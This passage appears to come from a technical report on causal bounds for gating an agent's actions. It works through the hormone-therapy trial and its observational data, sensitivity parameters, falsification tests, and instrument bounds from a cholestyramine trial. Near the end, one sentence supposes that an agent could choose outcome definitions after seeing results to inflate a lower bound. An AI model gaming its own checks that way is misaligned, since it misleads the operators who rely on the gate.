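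A language model could write a first draft of the causal graph. The small models that Vaidya and colleagues tested recovered the exact graph 83% of the time when a text named every causal link, but only 34% of the time when a natural story gave the same information among distracting details. The newer agents in CausalDS made almost no errors at this task, but Leban and colleagues had checked each story against the true graph, and the stories mentioned the hidden confounders. In the restart example, a model could not learn from the logs that engineers had been judging severity by eye, so someone would have to ask the engineers.

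Even with a correct graph, the version of CIVeX that Rovai tested doesn't use all the information in the logs. In principle a certificate may rest on an instrument or a sensitivity bound, but the program checks only for back-door and front-door adjustments. If neither exists, it calls for an experiment or abstains, even when the logs and the graph together imply that the effect is between, say, +1 and +5. A gate that calculated such bounds could execute the action without an experiment. This would help most with irreversible actions, because CIVeX can otherwise only abstain on them.

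## Hormone therapy: logged data that favoured a harmful action

Hormone therapy for menopause is a case with a real hidden confounder, which Rovai's outside datasets lacked. Researchers have both logged data and a large randomised trial on similar women, and the two gave opposite results.

Doctors prescribe the hormones to relieve symptoms such as hot flushes. In the 1990s, many also began prescribing them to prevent heart disease, because women who took hormones had less of it. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) puts the apparent reduction in coronary heart disease at 40–50%.

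The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a US research programme that began in 1991, ran a trial and an observational study side by side. The trial had 16,608 women and the observational study included 53,054 comparable women, according to *Designing Experiments Informed by Observational Studies* (Rosenman and Owen, 2021). The trial randomly assigned half of its participants to take oestrogen plus progestin and the other half to take a placebo. Women in the observational study made their own choices, and about a third of them took the same two hormones.

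In the trial, women on hormones had more heart disease than women on placebo. The first report, in 2002, gave a hazard ratio of 1.29 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.63), meaning that new cases of coronary heart disease occurred 29% faster in the hormone group. There were 37 cases a year per 10,000 women on hormones and 30 per 10,000 on placebo. The final analysis a year later lowered the ratio to 1.24, with an interval that started at 1.00. The trial was therefore fairly weak evidence that hormones cause heart disease, but strong evidence against a 40–50% reduction (a ratio of 0.5 to 0.6).

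The WHI stopped this trial about three years early because the harms, including breast cancer and heart disease, outweighed the benefits. Prescriptions then fell by 80%, according to Kallus and Zhou.

### Why the logs and the trial disagreed

The best-known explanation is that women who exercised, ate well and saw their doctors regularly were more likely to take hormones as a preventive treatment, and also less likely to develop heart disease. These habits were a hidden confounder, as severity was in the service restart example, because the records did not fully capture them.

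Confounding can also make a treatment look worse than it is. Kallus and Zhou point out that doctors tended to prescribe hormones to women with worse symptoms, which would make the hormones look less effective at relieving those symptoms. The same logs can therefore overstate one effect of an action and understate another.

Another explanation is that many hormone users in the observational study had been taking hormones for years when it began, whereas most women in the trial's hormone group started treatment when the trial did. If the extra risk is highest soon after starting, some women harmed by the hormones would have stopped taking them, or died, before they could join the observational study as users. The long-term users who remained would look unusually healthy.

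A 2005 reanalysis by Ross Prentice and other WHI investigators supports this explanation. When they adjusted only for age, the observational hazard ratios for heart disease, stroke and blood clots were 39–48% lower than those in the trial. When they also accounted for other confounders and the time since each woman started hormones, the two sets of results were similar, though some difference remained for stroke.

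Confounding explains only part of the timing problem. When a gate is used to decide whether to start a woman on hormones, the relevant effect is that of starting, but records of women who have tolerated hormones for ten years describe continuing. The same kind of mismatch arises when an engineer moves traffic before a restart, because the outcome reflects both steps.

The effect of hormones may also depend on age. Kallus and Zhou cite a clinical theory that oestrogen slows the early build-up of plaque in the arteries but worsens existing plaque. If so, hormones might help some younger women and harm older ones. The trial included few younger women, so it did not establish who, if anyone, should take hormones, and researchers still want to learn from the observational records.

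### Putting a limit on hidden confounding

A gate that rejects any logs with a possible hidden confounder would reject nearly all medical records. Sensitivity analysis is a compromise in which the analyst assumes a limit on how strong the hidden confounding could be, then works out which effects are possible within that limit.

Kallus and Zhou express the limit as a sensitivity parameter, Γ (the Greek letter gamma). It compares two chances that a patient received the treatment she did. The recorded chance, p, depends only on what the records contain, such as her age and blood pressure. The true chance, q, also depends on whatever the records leave out. The assumption is that the odds of treatment differ between the two by a factor of at most Γ:

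1/Γ ≤ [q / (1 − q)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)] ≤ Γ

At Γ = 1, the two chances are equal and there is no hidden confounding. At Γ = 2, a hidden factor could double or halve the odds. The cholesterol drug trial shows how to calculate bounds without assuming any such limit.

The limit matters because a standard way to estimate effects from logs gives each record a weight of 1 divided by the chance of the treatment that the patient received. Suppose that women with a certain set of recorded characteristics have a 25% chance of taking hormones. Each hormone user among them then gets a weight of 4, because she represents herself and three similar women who did not take them. If the true chance differs from 25%, this weight is wrong. With W as the weight from the recorded chance, the correct weight must lie between

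1 + (W − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(W − 1)

For this one woman, the calculation gives:

| Γ | Odds of taking hormones | True chance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 4 |
| 2 | Between 1 to 6 and 2 to 3 | 14% to 40% | 2.5 to 7 |

At Γ = 2, she could represent anywhere from 2.5 to 7 women. More records would make the 25% estimate more precise but would not narrow this range.

The restart logs show how this affects a whole dataset. Engineers restarted the service in half of all incidents, so every record has a recorded chance of 50% and its highest possible weight is Γ times its lowest. To find the worst case for restarting, the analyst gives the highest weight to restarts that failed and the lowest to restarts that worked, and does the reverse for incidents without a restart. This gives:

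Lowest recovery rate with a restart = 340 / (340 + 160Γ)

Highest recovery rate without a restart = 210Γ / (210Γ + 290)

The worst-case effect is the difference between these two rates. Swapping the high and low weights gives the best case.

| Assumed Γ | Worst-case effect of a restart | Best-case effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +26 points | +26 points | −10 points |
| 1.5 | +7 points | +44 points | −10 points |
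| 2 | −8 points | +54 points | −10 points |
| 4 | −40 points | +74 points | −10 points |

In this example, the true value of Γ is 4, because the recorded odds of a restart were 1 to 1 but the true odds were 4 to 1 in mild incidents and 1 to 4 in severe ones. A gate that assumed Γ = 1.5 would approve the harmful restart with an apparent margin of 7 points. The worst-case benefit first reaches zero at about Γ = 1.7, the critical value, which is the smallest amount of hidden confounding that could account for the whole benefit.

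### A gate that compares a new policy with current practice

Kallus and Zhou apply this idea to policies, which are rules for choosing a treatment based on a patient's recorded characteristics. One policy might be to offer hormones to women under 60 with severe symptoms. The method compares each candidate policy with a baseline, usually the current standard of care.

The comparison uses regret, the average outcome under the new policy minus the average outcome under the baseline. Outcomes are scored so that lower is better, so positive regret means that the new policy does worse. The method has two layers:

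1. For each candidate policy, it finds the weights within the limits set by Γ that make the policy's regret as high as possible. This is the worst-case regret.
2. It chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

The first step is quick to compute. The program sorts the records by how strongly they count against the new policy. It then tries each possible cut-off, giving high weights to the records above it and low weights to those below. It also rescales the weights within each treatment group, so a hidden factor that raised every weight equally would have no effect.

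The baseline has zero regret relative to itself, so if it is among the candidates, the policy the method chooses has a worst-case regret of zero or less. A negative value means the new policy beats the baseline even under the least favourable confounding that Γ allows, so a gate could approve it. If no candidate has a negative value, the gate keeps the baseline. CIVeX would have experimented or abstained in either case.

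Kallus and Zhou prove that, with a stated probability, the true regret exceeds the worst-case estimate by at most a margin for sampling error. This margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records. The proof assumes that Γ is large enough, that outcomes stay within fixed limits and that every type of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. It also requires a fairly simple set of candidate policies, since a very flexible policy could fit noise in the records.

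If the method assumes no hidden confounding (Γ = 1), it picks the same policy whatever the baseline. With Γ above 1, it moves away from the baseline only when the evidence is strong, so it protects patients only if the baseline is safe. Kallus and Zhou used "treat nobody" as the baseline for hormones. A hospital in the 1990s that already prescribed hormones for prevention might have chosen "treat everybody", and a cautious gate would then have tended to keep prescribing them.

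A version for milder confounding also limits the average change in the weights, which suits cases where a hidden factor influenced treatment for only a few patients. The sepsis case extends Γ to treatments that involve a sequence of decisions.

### How the method performed on the WHI data

Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 confounded records from the observational study. They then evaluated them on data from 13,594 women in the trial to test whether the policies did good or harm.

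The outcomes were semi-synthetic. Kallus and Zhou took each woman's actual systolic blood pressure and, if she took hormones, subtracted an invented bonus to represent benefits such as relief from hot flushes. They varied the bonus from 0.5 to 1.5 points. The outcome did not include heart disease, so the test does not show whether the method would have prevented the harm that made the trial famous.

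With a bonus of 0.93, policies from two standard methods that assume no hidden confounding did worse than treating nobody. The results for the robust method depended on Γ:

| Γ | Regret in the trial, compared with treating nobody |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | +0.24 (worse) |
| 1.13 | +0.08 (worse) |
| 1.15 | −0.21 (better) |
| 1.20 | −0.47 (better) |
| 1.25 | −0.13 (better) |
| 1.35 | +0.08 (worse) |
| 7.4 | 0.00 (same) |

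At low values of Γ, the method relied too heavily on the records and chose a harmful policy. At around 1.2, it found a policy that improved on the baseline. As Γ grew further, the worst case became so severe that no policy could beat the baseline, and the method returned to treating nobody.

With a small bonus, hormones harmed almost everyone, and the robust method mostly avoided this by staying at or near the baseline. With a large bonus, nearly everyone benefited, and the standard methods did better because they treated more women. In the middle range, the robust policies tended to treat younger women, which fits the clinical theory about age.

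The method did not avoid harm at every setting. With a bonus of 1.43, the policy for Γ = 1.05 improved on the baseline by 0.18 points, but the policy for Γ = 1.28 was 0.51 points worse than treating nobody. This does not contradict the guarantee, which includes a margin for sampling error and depends on Γ being large enough. Kallus and Zhou's table of results has no margins of error, so chance may explain some of the differences. Still, someone with no trial to check against would find it hard to choose a Γ in the narrow range of roughly 1.15 to 1.25.

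### Who can justify a value of Γ

The logs are not enough to determine the true value of Γ, so someone has to argue for a value based on knowledge of how people made the decisions. For hormone therapy, doctors who know why some women asked for treatment and others refused it could make that argument.

Recorded variables can help indicate how strong hidden confounding might be. The analyst removes one of them from the records, recalculates each patient's chance of treatment and measures how much the odds change. In the WHI data, removing a variable usually changed the odds by a factor of between 0.8 and 1.2, although a few variables, such as age, changed them more. Kallus and Zhou conclude that if no hidden factor is as informative as age, a policy should be safe for confounding in about that range. Since a factor of 0.8 is as strong as one of 1.25, this means protecting against a Γ of roughly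 1.2 to 1.25.

They then check how a policy designed for one value of Γ would perform if the true value were higher. On the WHI data, a policy designed for Γ = 1.14 kept its worst-case regret under control for true values up to about 1.2, and lost little if the confounding was weaker. A policy designed for Γ = 1.05 could do considerable harm at true values of only 1.1 to 1.2.

A weakness of this benchmark is that the hidden factor could be stronger than the recorded ones. People may have left it out of the records because it was hard to measure. Several weak hidden factors can also add up to a strong one. An operator should therefore record who chose Γ and why, just as CIVeX records the committed graph.

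### Checking the logs against a past trial

An earlier trial of the same action can provide evidence about hidden confounding that is missing from the logs. If the logs are unconfounded and the two populations respond in the same way, the trial and the logs should show the same effect for people with the same recorded characteristics.

De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, turn this into a lower bound on the strength of confounding. They start at Γ = 1 and calculate the range of effects consistent with the logs. If the effect measured in the trial falls outside that range by more than sampling error can explain, the true confounding must be stronger, so they raise Γ and try again. The lower bound is the first value at which the trial's result fits.

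They then compare the lower bound with the critical value. If the lower bound is higher, the hidden confounding is strong enough to explain away the logged effect, and the method flags the logs as unreliable. In the restart example, a large trial would show an effect of −10 points. The smallest Γ at which the logs are consistent with that effect is about 2.1, which is the lower bound. This is well below the true value of 4, but it exceeds the critical value of 1.7, so the method would flag the logs.

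De Bartolomeis and colleagues ran the check on two versions of the WHI observational data. One included women who had been taking hormones for up to 20 years. The other left out previous users to remove the influence of time since starting hormones, which they regard as a strong hidden confounder.

| Outcome | Women included | Critical value | Lower bound | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | With long-term users | 1.164 | 1.224 | Yes |
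| Heart disease | Without previous users | 1.017 | 1.009 | No |
| Stroke | With long-term users | 1.172 | 1.207 | Yes |
| Stroke | Without previous users | 1.017 | 1.052 | Yes |

These results match the earlier reanalysis, in which timing accounted for most of the heart disease gap but not all of the stroke gap. A simpler check that flagged any confounding would have rejected the data in all four cases.

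The critical value of 1.164 means that a hidden factor that changed the odds of taking hormones by about 16% could have cancelled the apparent protection against heart disease. That is within the range Kallus and Zhou found by removing ordinary recorded variables, so a sensitivity analysis could have shown, before the trial results were available, that a gate should not rely on these logs.

The check did not flag the result for heart disease, but that result would not justify approving hormones either. Its critical value is only 1.017, so almost any hidden confounding could change the sign of the effect. The check found no evidence that the remaining confounding was strong enough to matter, but the logged data no longer strongly supported a benefit.

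### Why passing a test does not clear the logs

A test that compares only average effects can miss confounding that cancels out. Suppose the logs overstate a drug's benefit by 10 points in younger patients and understate it by 10 points in older ones. If the two groups are the same size, the average will match the trial exactly, but a gate that decides patient by patient will misjudge the benefit for both groups.

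*Falsification of Internal and External Validity in Observational Studies* (Hussain, Shih and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for such differences. For each person, it computes the gap between the effect estimated from the logs and the effect estimated from the trial. Individual gaps are very noisy, but if the two sources agree, the gaps should average zero for every type of patient. The test multiplies the gaps for each pair of people and gives more weight to pairs with similar characteristics. If similar people tend to have gaps in the same direction, the total is large and the test rejects the logs. It also shows doctors which groups of patients the two sources disagree about most.

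They tried the test on repeated random resamples of the WHI data. The outcome combined heart disease, stroke, blood clots in the lung, two cancers, hip fracture and death from other causes. To see how well the test detected bias, they also removed some of the women who had neither taken hormones nor fallen ill, which made hormones look better than they were.

| Chance of removing each such woman | New test rejects | Test of the average effect rejects | Test of four preset groups rejects |
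|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29% | 32% | 17% |
| 5% | 67% | 58% | 40% |
| 10% | 94% | 88% | 67% |
| 15% | 100% | 98% | 91% |

The new test was the best at detecting the added bias, but on the original data it rejected only 29% of the resamples. A gate that accepted the logs whenever the test passed would have accepted them 71% of the time, in one of the best-known examples of confounding in medicine. The combined outcome may partly explain the low rejection rate, because hormones affect its components differently and these effects can offset one another.

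De Bartolomeis and colleagues describe further limits of tests like these. Their lower bound can be far below the true strength of confounding, especially if the hidden factor has little connection with the outcome. The bound also applies only to the kinds of people who took part in the trial. Confounding could be much stronger among everyone else, and a gate often relies most on the logs for those people.

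A failed test is also ambiguous. Hussain and colleagues note that the logs and the trial might disagree because of a hidden confounder or because the two populations respond differently to treatment. In either case, a gate should not apply the logged effect to the people in the trial. Better records could correct for confounding, but a difference between populations might call for a new trial.

Logs that fail a test can still help in planning that trial. Rosenman and Owen use the logs to decide how many participants to recruit from each group and how many of those participants to treat. They use Γ to allow for hidden confounding in the logs, then look for the plan that compares best with a standard design in the worst case. The gains in precision are modest, but the trial's estimates stay unbiased because the logs influence only its design.

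### Limiting unnecessary treatment

A treatment policy can improve the average outcome and still expose many patients to side effects without helping them. *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (Ek and Zachariah, 2025) addresses this by limiting the share of treated patients who have a bad outcome despite treatment. "Partial identifiability" means the data can only narrow this share to a range.

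In the example, patients are between 30 and 80 years old. Without treatment, 80% fail to recover. With treatment, the failure rate is zero at age 30 and rises by one percentage point per year of age, to 50% at age 80. Treating everyone gives the most recoveries, but half of the treated 80-year-olds would go through an aggressive treatment and still not recover. A hospital might decide to allow such failures in at most 20% of treated patients.

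Their method splits the logs in half. With the first half, it learns a set of candidate policies, from cautious to permissive, using the highest weights that Γ allows. With the second half, it calculates an upper confidence bound on the share of treated patients who do not benefit. It then picks the policy with the lowest estimated worst-case rate of bad outcomes overall, among those that keep this bound below the hospital's limit. The guarantee is:

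P(share of treated patients who do not benefit ≤ limit) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the accepted chance of error, 10% in their experiments, and it accounts for sampling error. A separate parameter, Γ, accounts for hidden confounding, and CIVeX's 5% bound has no such parameter.

Ek and Zachariah tested the method on 1,000 simulated datasets with a hidden confounder of strength Γ = 2. With Γ set to 1, which assumes no hidden confounding, the share of treated patients who did not benefit exceeded the limit too often. With Γ set to 2, the guarantee held, but the policy treated fewer patients, so more patients overall failed to recover. They also applied the method to 4,218 pupils from a randomised trial of small school classes, where it stayed within its limits. That test set Γ to 1, so it did not examine protection against hidden confounding.

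The quantity this method controls differs from a false execution. A treated patient who fails to recover might not have recovered without treatment either, so the treatment may have caused side effects without making the main outcome worse. Conversely, a policy could stay within the limit while treating some patients who would have been better off without treatment. The limit also applies to treated patients as a whole, so Ek and Zachariah recommend controlling the risk separately within groups, such as age bands, when risks differ widely between them.

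## A cholesterol drug trial: bounding an effect with a causal graph

Kallus and Zhou's method works only if someone can justify a value of Γ. An analyst can instead calculate bounds without assuming any limit on the strength of hidden confounding, but from logs alone these bounds are too wide to show that an action helps. A causal graph can narrow them. In a trial of the cholesterol drug cholestyramine, it narrows them enough for a gate to use, even though 39% of the patients assigned to the drug did not take it.

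### Bounds from the logs alone

To know the recovery rate under an imposed restart, the gate would need the outcome of all 1,000 incidents with a restart. The logs contain 500 of those outcomes, 340 of them recoveries. The other 500 are missing because engineers left those incidents alone. If none of them would have recovered after a restart, the total is 340; if all of them would have, it is 840. So

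0.34 ≤ P(Y=1 | do(T=1)) ≤ 0.84

The same reasoning applies to leaving every incident alone. The logs contain 210 recoveries without a restart and lack 500 outcomes, which gives

0.21 ≤ P(Y=1 | do(T=0)) ≤ 0.71

The lowest possible effect is 0.34 − 0.71 = −0.37 and the highest is 0.84 − 0.21 = +0.63. The true values (0.50, 0.60 and −0.10) all lie inside their intervals. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues, 2014) credits James Robins and Charles Manski with deriving these bounds independently, in 1989 and 1990. The bounds assume that the records are a random sample, that the action has only one form and that acting in one case does not affect another. They are also sharp, meaning that nobody can derive a narrower interval without further assumptions.

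For a yes/no outcome, the interval for the effect always has a width of 1. The logs don't record what would have happened with a restart in the incidents that engineers left alone, or without one in the incidents where they restarted, and these two groups' shares add up to 1. With no data, the effect could lie anywhere from −1 to +1, so the logs halve the range. Different logs would shift the interval without changing its width.

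The interval also always contains zero. Each incident has only one recorded outcome, so the logs are always consistent with restarts making no difference to any incident. Logs alone can therefore never show whether acting is better or worse than not acting.

These bounds can show that an action meets an absolute safety threshold. Suppose the operator requires that at least 30% of incidents recover after an imposed restart. The lower bound on recovery is 34%, so the restart meets this requirement however strong the confounding is. The width of the bounds equals the share of cases in which the action wasn't taken, so they are tightest for actions that people take nearly every time. If doctors gave a drug to 95% of patients, and 1% of all patients took it and had a severe reaction, then giving it to everyone would cause severe reactions in 1% to 6%. Meeting an absolute threshold is not a reason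 to act, though, because the restart meets it and still leads to fewer recoveries than leaving the service alone.

The sensitivity analysis of the same logs gave a wider range at Γ = 4, from −40 to +74 points. That method let the weights of the restarted incidents add up to more than 1,000, the actual number of incidents. Both ranges contain the true effect, so a gate can use the narrower one.

Knowing the direction of the confounding tightens one end of the interval. Richardson and colleagues use a hypothetical group of 2,000 HIV patients. Of the 1,400 who chose to take the drug AZT, 500 died, and so did 500 of the 600 who did not take it. The bounds on AZT's effect on the death rate are −70 and +30 percentage points. But if the patients who took AZT were on average at least as ill as the others, the raw comparison can only understate the benefit, and AZT lowers the death rate by at least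 48 points.

That argument is risky for a gate because an operator who wrongly believed that engineers had restarted the more severe incidents would treat the logged +26 points as the lowest possible effect and approve a harmful restart. The engineers restarted the milder ones, so +26 is the highest possible effect and the range is −37 to +26.

### A trial in which some patients skipped the drug

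Richardson and colleagues reproduce data that Pearl published on 337 participants in a randomised trial of cholestyramine. Patients were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, but they decided whether to take it. A patient counted as responding if their cholesterol fell by at least 28 units.

| Assigned to | Took drug, responded | Took drug, no response | Did not take drug, responded | Did not take drug, no response |
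|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 47.3% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 31.5% |
| Placebo | 0% | 0% | 8.1% | 91.9% |

Comparing patients who took the drug with patients who did not would be confounded, as in the restart example, because people who skip their medicine may also eat differently, for example. Comparing the two assigned groups avoids this problem and gives response rates of 54.6% and 8.1%, a difference of 46.5 points. But this difference is the effect of assigning the drug, and a gate that decides whether a nurse administers a dose requires the effect of taking it.

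Write Z for the assignment, D for taking the drug and Y for the response. The graph is:

Z → D (assignment influences whether the patient takes the drug)

D → Y (the drug influences the response)

D ↔ Y (something unrecorded influences both)

Z is an instrument for D, as the subsidy was for irrigation in the CausalDS example.

Nobody in the placebo group took the drug, so that group's response rate, 8.1%, is the rate under do(D=0). In the group assigned to the drug, 47.3% took it and responded, while 38.8% did not take it, so their responses to it are unknown. The response rate if everyone took the drug, do(D=1), therefore lies between 47.3% and 47.3 + 38.8 = 86.1%. Subtracting 8.1 from each end gives an effect between +39.2 and +78.0 points.

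A hospital that wanted an improvement of at least 20 points could approve the drug on this evidence without knowing whether the effect is closer to 40 or 75. CIVeX, which does not calculate such bounds, would have requested an experiment or abstained.

### Sixteen types of patient

The short calculation requires that nobody in the placebo group took the drug. Balke and Pearl's *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013, first presented in 1994) gives a method that works for any pattern of compliance.

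The hidden common cause could be anything, including income, memory or genes. But when every recorded variable is yes/no, it can matter in only a limited number of ways. A patient has one of four compliance types:

- never takes the drug
- takes it only if assigned to it
- takes it only if assigned to the placebo
- always takes it

The same patient also has one of four response types:

- never responds
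- responds only with the drug (helped)
- responds only without the drug (hurt)
- responds either way

Together these make 16 combinations. The unknowns are the shares of patients in each combination, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The drug's effect is the share of patients it helps minus the share it hurts.

Each percentage in the trial data is a sum of some of these shares. Patients who were assigned to the drug, took it and responded either always take it or take it only when assigned to it. They also either respond only with the drug or respond with or without it. These two conditions allow four of the 16 types, whose shares add up to 47.3%. The other seven percentages give similar equations. Random assignment makes the 16 shares the same in both groups, so all eight equations have the same unknowns.

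Finding the smallest and largest values of a sum, subject to equations and limits that are also sums, is a linear programme. Standard software solves such problems exactly. This one is small enough that Balke and Pearl also worked out the answer as formulas. The lower bound is the largest of several combinations of the observed frequencies, and the upper bound is the smallest of eight. For cholestyramine, the combinations that set the bounds are:

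Lower: P(Y=1, D=1 | Z=1) + P(Y=0, D=0 | Z=0) − 1 = 0.473 + 0.919 − 1 = 0.392

Upper: 1 − P(Y=0, D=1 | Z=1) − P(Y=1, D=0 | Z=0) = 1 − 0.139 − 0.081 = 0.780

These match the short calculation and the figures that Richardson and colleagues report.

The solutions themselves show where the uncertainty comes from. Since nobody in the placebo group took the drug, the shares of patients who always take it or take it only on placebo are zero, which leaves eight types. One set of shares that produces each bound is:

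| Compliance | Response | Share at the lower bound | Share at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the drug if assigned to it | Helped | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Takes the drug if assigned to it | Never responds | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Takes the drug if assigned to it | Responds either way | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Takes the drug if assigned to it | Hurt | 0% | 0% |
| Never takes the drug | Helped | 0% | 31.5% |
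| Never takes the drug | Never responds | 31.5% | 0% |
| Never takes the drug | Responds either way | 0% | 7.3% |
| Never takes the drug | Hurt | 7.3% | 0% |

Patients who take the drug when assigned to it contribute +46.5 points in both columns. All the uncertainty comes from the 38.8% of patients who never take it. At worst, the drug would have prevented a response in those who responded without it (7.3% of all patients), making the effect 46.5 − 7.3 = 39.2 points. At best, it would have helped all those who did not respond (31.5% of all patients), making the effect 46.5 + 31.5 = 78.0 points.

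An analyst who is willing to assume more can narrow the range:

| Assumption added to the graph | Effect of the drug |
|---|---|
| None | +39.2 to +78.0 points |
| The drug never prevents a response | +46.5 to +78.0 points |
| The drug helps those who skip it as much, on average, as those who take it | +76.0 points |

The single figure in the last row comes from an instrumental variable formula that economists often use. It divides the 46.5-point difference between the assigned groups by the 61.2% who took the drug. The result is only as reliable as the added assumption, because nobody observed how the patients who skipped the drug would have responded to it.

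Bounds from an instrument can also contradict both obvious comparisons. Balke and Pearl invent an antacid, PeptAid, whose marketer posts free samples to a random tenth of the households in a city. In their invented data, 50% of the people who took PeptAid developed ulcers, compared with 26% of the rest. Ulcers were also more common among people who received a sample (81% against 36%). Yet the linear programme shows that PeptAid lowers the ulcer rate by 15 to 23 percentage points on average. This is partly because people who received a sample were, oddly, less likely to take PeptAid than people who did not (31% against 64%).

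### What the missing arrows claim

The bounds need no assumption about the hidden common cause of D and Y. They depend on two kinds of link that the graph leaves out:

- Z → Y is absent, so assignment affects the response only through taking the drug. A placebo supports this claim, because patients who don't know their assignment cannot react to it.
- Z has no double-headed edge to D or Y, so nothing unrecorded influences both the assignment and the patient's behaviour or response. Randomisation supports this claim.

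If patients assigned to the drug guessed from its taste that they had it and improved their diets, some of the rise in responses would be due to diet. If assignment alone raised the response rate by 10 points, the rate without the drug in that group would be 18.1% rather than 8.1%, and the lower bound on the drug's effect would fall from 39.2 to 29.2 points. The bound would reach zero if assignment alone added 39.2 points. With no limit on the direct influence of assignment on response, the trial data are consistent with a drug that does nothing, and the interval from 39.2 to 78.0 points could miss the true effect.

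The data can sometimes show that the graph is wrong. If the graph is correct, patients who skip the drug and respond anyway would also have responded on placebo, so their share of the drug group cannot exceed the placebo group's response rate, apart from sampling error. In the trial these figures are 7.3% and 8.1%. If 9% of the drug group had skipped the drug and responded, the linear programme would have had no solution, because no set of shares could have fitted the data. A solution does not prove the graph correct, since assignment can directly affect the response without breaking this limit.

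An operations team could create an instrument for the service restart by showing engineers a "consider restarting" prompt, which they could ignore, in a random half of incidents. But if the prompt also made them look at the incident sooner, it would affect recovery directly, and the graph would be wrong to omit an arrow from prompt to recovery. The prompt would also have to change what most engineers do. In the cholestyramine trial, the width of the interval equals the share of assigned patients who skipped the drug. If a similar share of engineers ignored the prompt, the interval would probably be too wide to reveal a harm of 10 points.

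The graph also assumes a definition of taking the drug. Patients took different amounts, so the analyst has to choose which range of doses counts as treatment, and also how large a fall in cholesterol counts as a response. *Probabilistic Counterfactuals* (Balke and Pearl, 1997) plots the bounds for a range of both choices. An operator should fix these definitions before seeing the results, because an agent that chose them afterwards could pick whichever gave the highest lower bound.

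### A decision rule for bounds

Let L and U be the lower and upper bounds on the effect, and τ the smallest effect that justifies the action after its costs. The gate's four choices then become:

- Execute if L is at least τ.
- Reject if U is below τ.
- Otherwise, experiment if the action is cheap and reversible enough to try out.
- Otherwise, abstain.

When the effect is identifiable, L and U coincide, and the rule reduces to comparing a single estimate with a threshold. The two running examples give:

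| Action | Bounds on the effect | Smallest acceptable effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholestyramine | +39 to +78 points | +20 points | Execute |
| Cholestyramine | +39 to +78 points | +50 points | Experiment or abstain |
| Cholestyramine | +39 to +78 points | +80 points | Reject |
| Service restart | −37 to +63 points | 0 points | Experiment |

Every value between the bounds fits the data equally well, so the midpoint is no better an estimate than any other. Preferring one value to another requires outside knowledge or a new experiment. The midpoint for the restart is +13 points, so a gate that used midpoints as estimates would execute a harmful action.

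If the graph is correct and the data are plentiful, a system that follows this rule never executes an action whose average effect is below τ. An action that passes can still harm some people. In the PeptAid example, the same data imply that at least 93% of the people who received a sample, took it and developed an ulcer would not have had the ulcer without PeptAid.

### Width and sampling error

The bounds on the drug's effect in the cholestyramine trial would still be 38.8 points apart even if the researchers recruited a million patients who skipped the drug at the same rate. Sampling error is a separate problem that makes each bound uncertain. Pearl wrote that an experimenter could "categorically state" that the drug raises the response rate by at least 39.2 points, but Richardson and colleagues point out that this ignores sampling error.

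If about half of the 337 patients were in each group, the standard formula for a difference between two proportions gives a 95% lower confidence bound on L and a matching upper confidence bound on U:

| Patients | Lower end, allowing for sampling error | Upper end, allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 337 | +32 points | +84 points |
| 33,700 | +38.5 points | +78.6 points |
| Unlimited | +39.2 points | +78.0 points |

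A gate should apply the decision rule to the figures that allow for sampling error, and record which problem prevents a decision. With a threshold of +35, the estimate of L clears the threshold but its confidence bound does not, so data from more patients of the same kind could be enough to decide. With a threshold of +50, more such data could not be enough, and the gate would need a stronger assumption or a trial in which the patients who tend to skip the drug actually take it.

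The general formulas need extra care with small samples because their lower bound is the largest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. A gate that puts an ordinary confidence interval around that largest estimate would allow execution somewhat too often.

### When the graph is only partly known

A developer who cannot settle on one graph can calculate the bounds under each candidate and keep the lowest L and the highest U. The combined interval is valid if the true graph is among the candidates. Similarly, CIVeX keeps the lowest of its lower confidence bounds for identifiable effects.

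Suppose the developer is unsure whether assignment to cholestyramine directly influenced the response. Under the original graph, the effect is between +39.2 and +78.0 points. If the graph includes Z → Y, the placebo group no longer shows how the assigned patients would have responded without the drug, and only the calculation for logs applies. Using the drug group alone, this gives −21.2 to +78.8 points. This range contains the original one, so it is also the combined interval, and the gate can no longer execute. A firm limit on the direct influence, such as the 10 points above, would keep the lower bound positive.

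Adding candidate graphs can widen the interval but never narrow it. With only two recorded variables, T and Y, Manski's interval already covers every possible graph. If there is no hidden confounder, the effect of T on Y is the difference in the logged data, which lies inside the interval. If Y influences T but T does not influence Y, the effect is zero, which also lies inside.

### Larger graphs, continuous doses and learned bounds

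The number of types grows quickly with the size of the graph. A yes/no variable with one yes/no cause can respond in four ways, as in the trial. With two causes there are 16 ways, with three 256 and with four 65,536. Larger graphs can also make the problem harder to solve because it is no longer linear. If the graph has two unrelated hidden factors, the share of cases with a given combination of types is a product of two unknowns. Software may then take too long to find the exact bounds, or return a value that is not the true minimum or maximum.

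Bellot (2026), in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, gives conditions that an analyst can check from the graph, and proves that a single linear programme still gives the sharp bounds if and only if they hold. Only the programme has to be linear, so the variables may influence one another in any way. The result covers graphs in which each group of variables linked by double-headed edges has at most two hidden causes. Each variable must have a limited number of values, and every combination of values must occur in the data.

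Suppose an agent plans two steps, each with its own hidden confounder. A linear programme can bound the sum of the two success probabilities, but not the probability that both steps succeed, because that multiplies two unknowns. Bellot's software package, partialid, uses linear programming where it applies and slower methods elsewhere. In its job-training example, the user adds the assumption that training never leaves anyone unemployed who would otherwise have had a job. The package then calculates that if everyone were trained, between 55.7% and 85.7% would be employed.

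None of this covers an action with a continuous range of values, such as a dose in milligrams or a server's memory limit. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (Zhang, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two simulated systems that produce identical logs of doses and outcomes. A dose of zero is the best choice on average in one system and the worst in the other.

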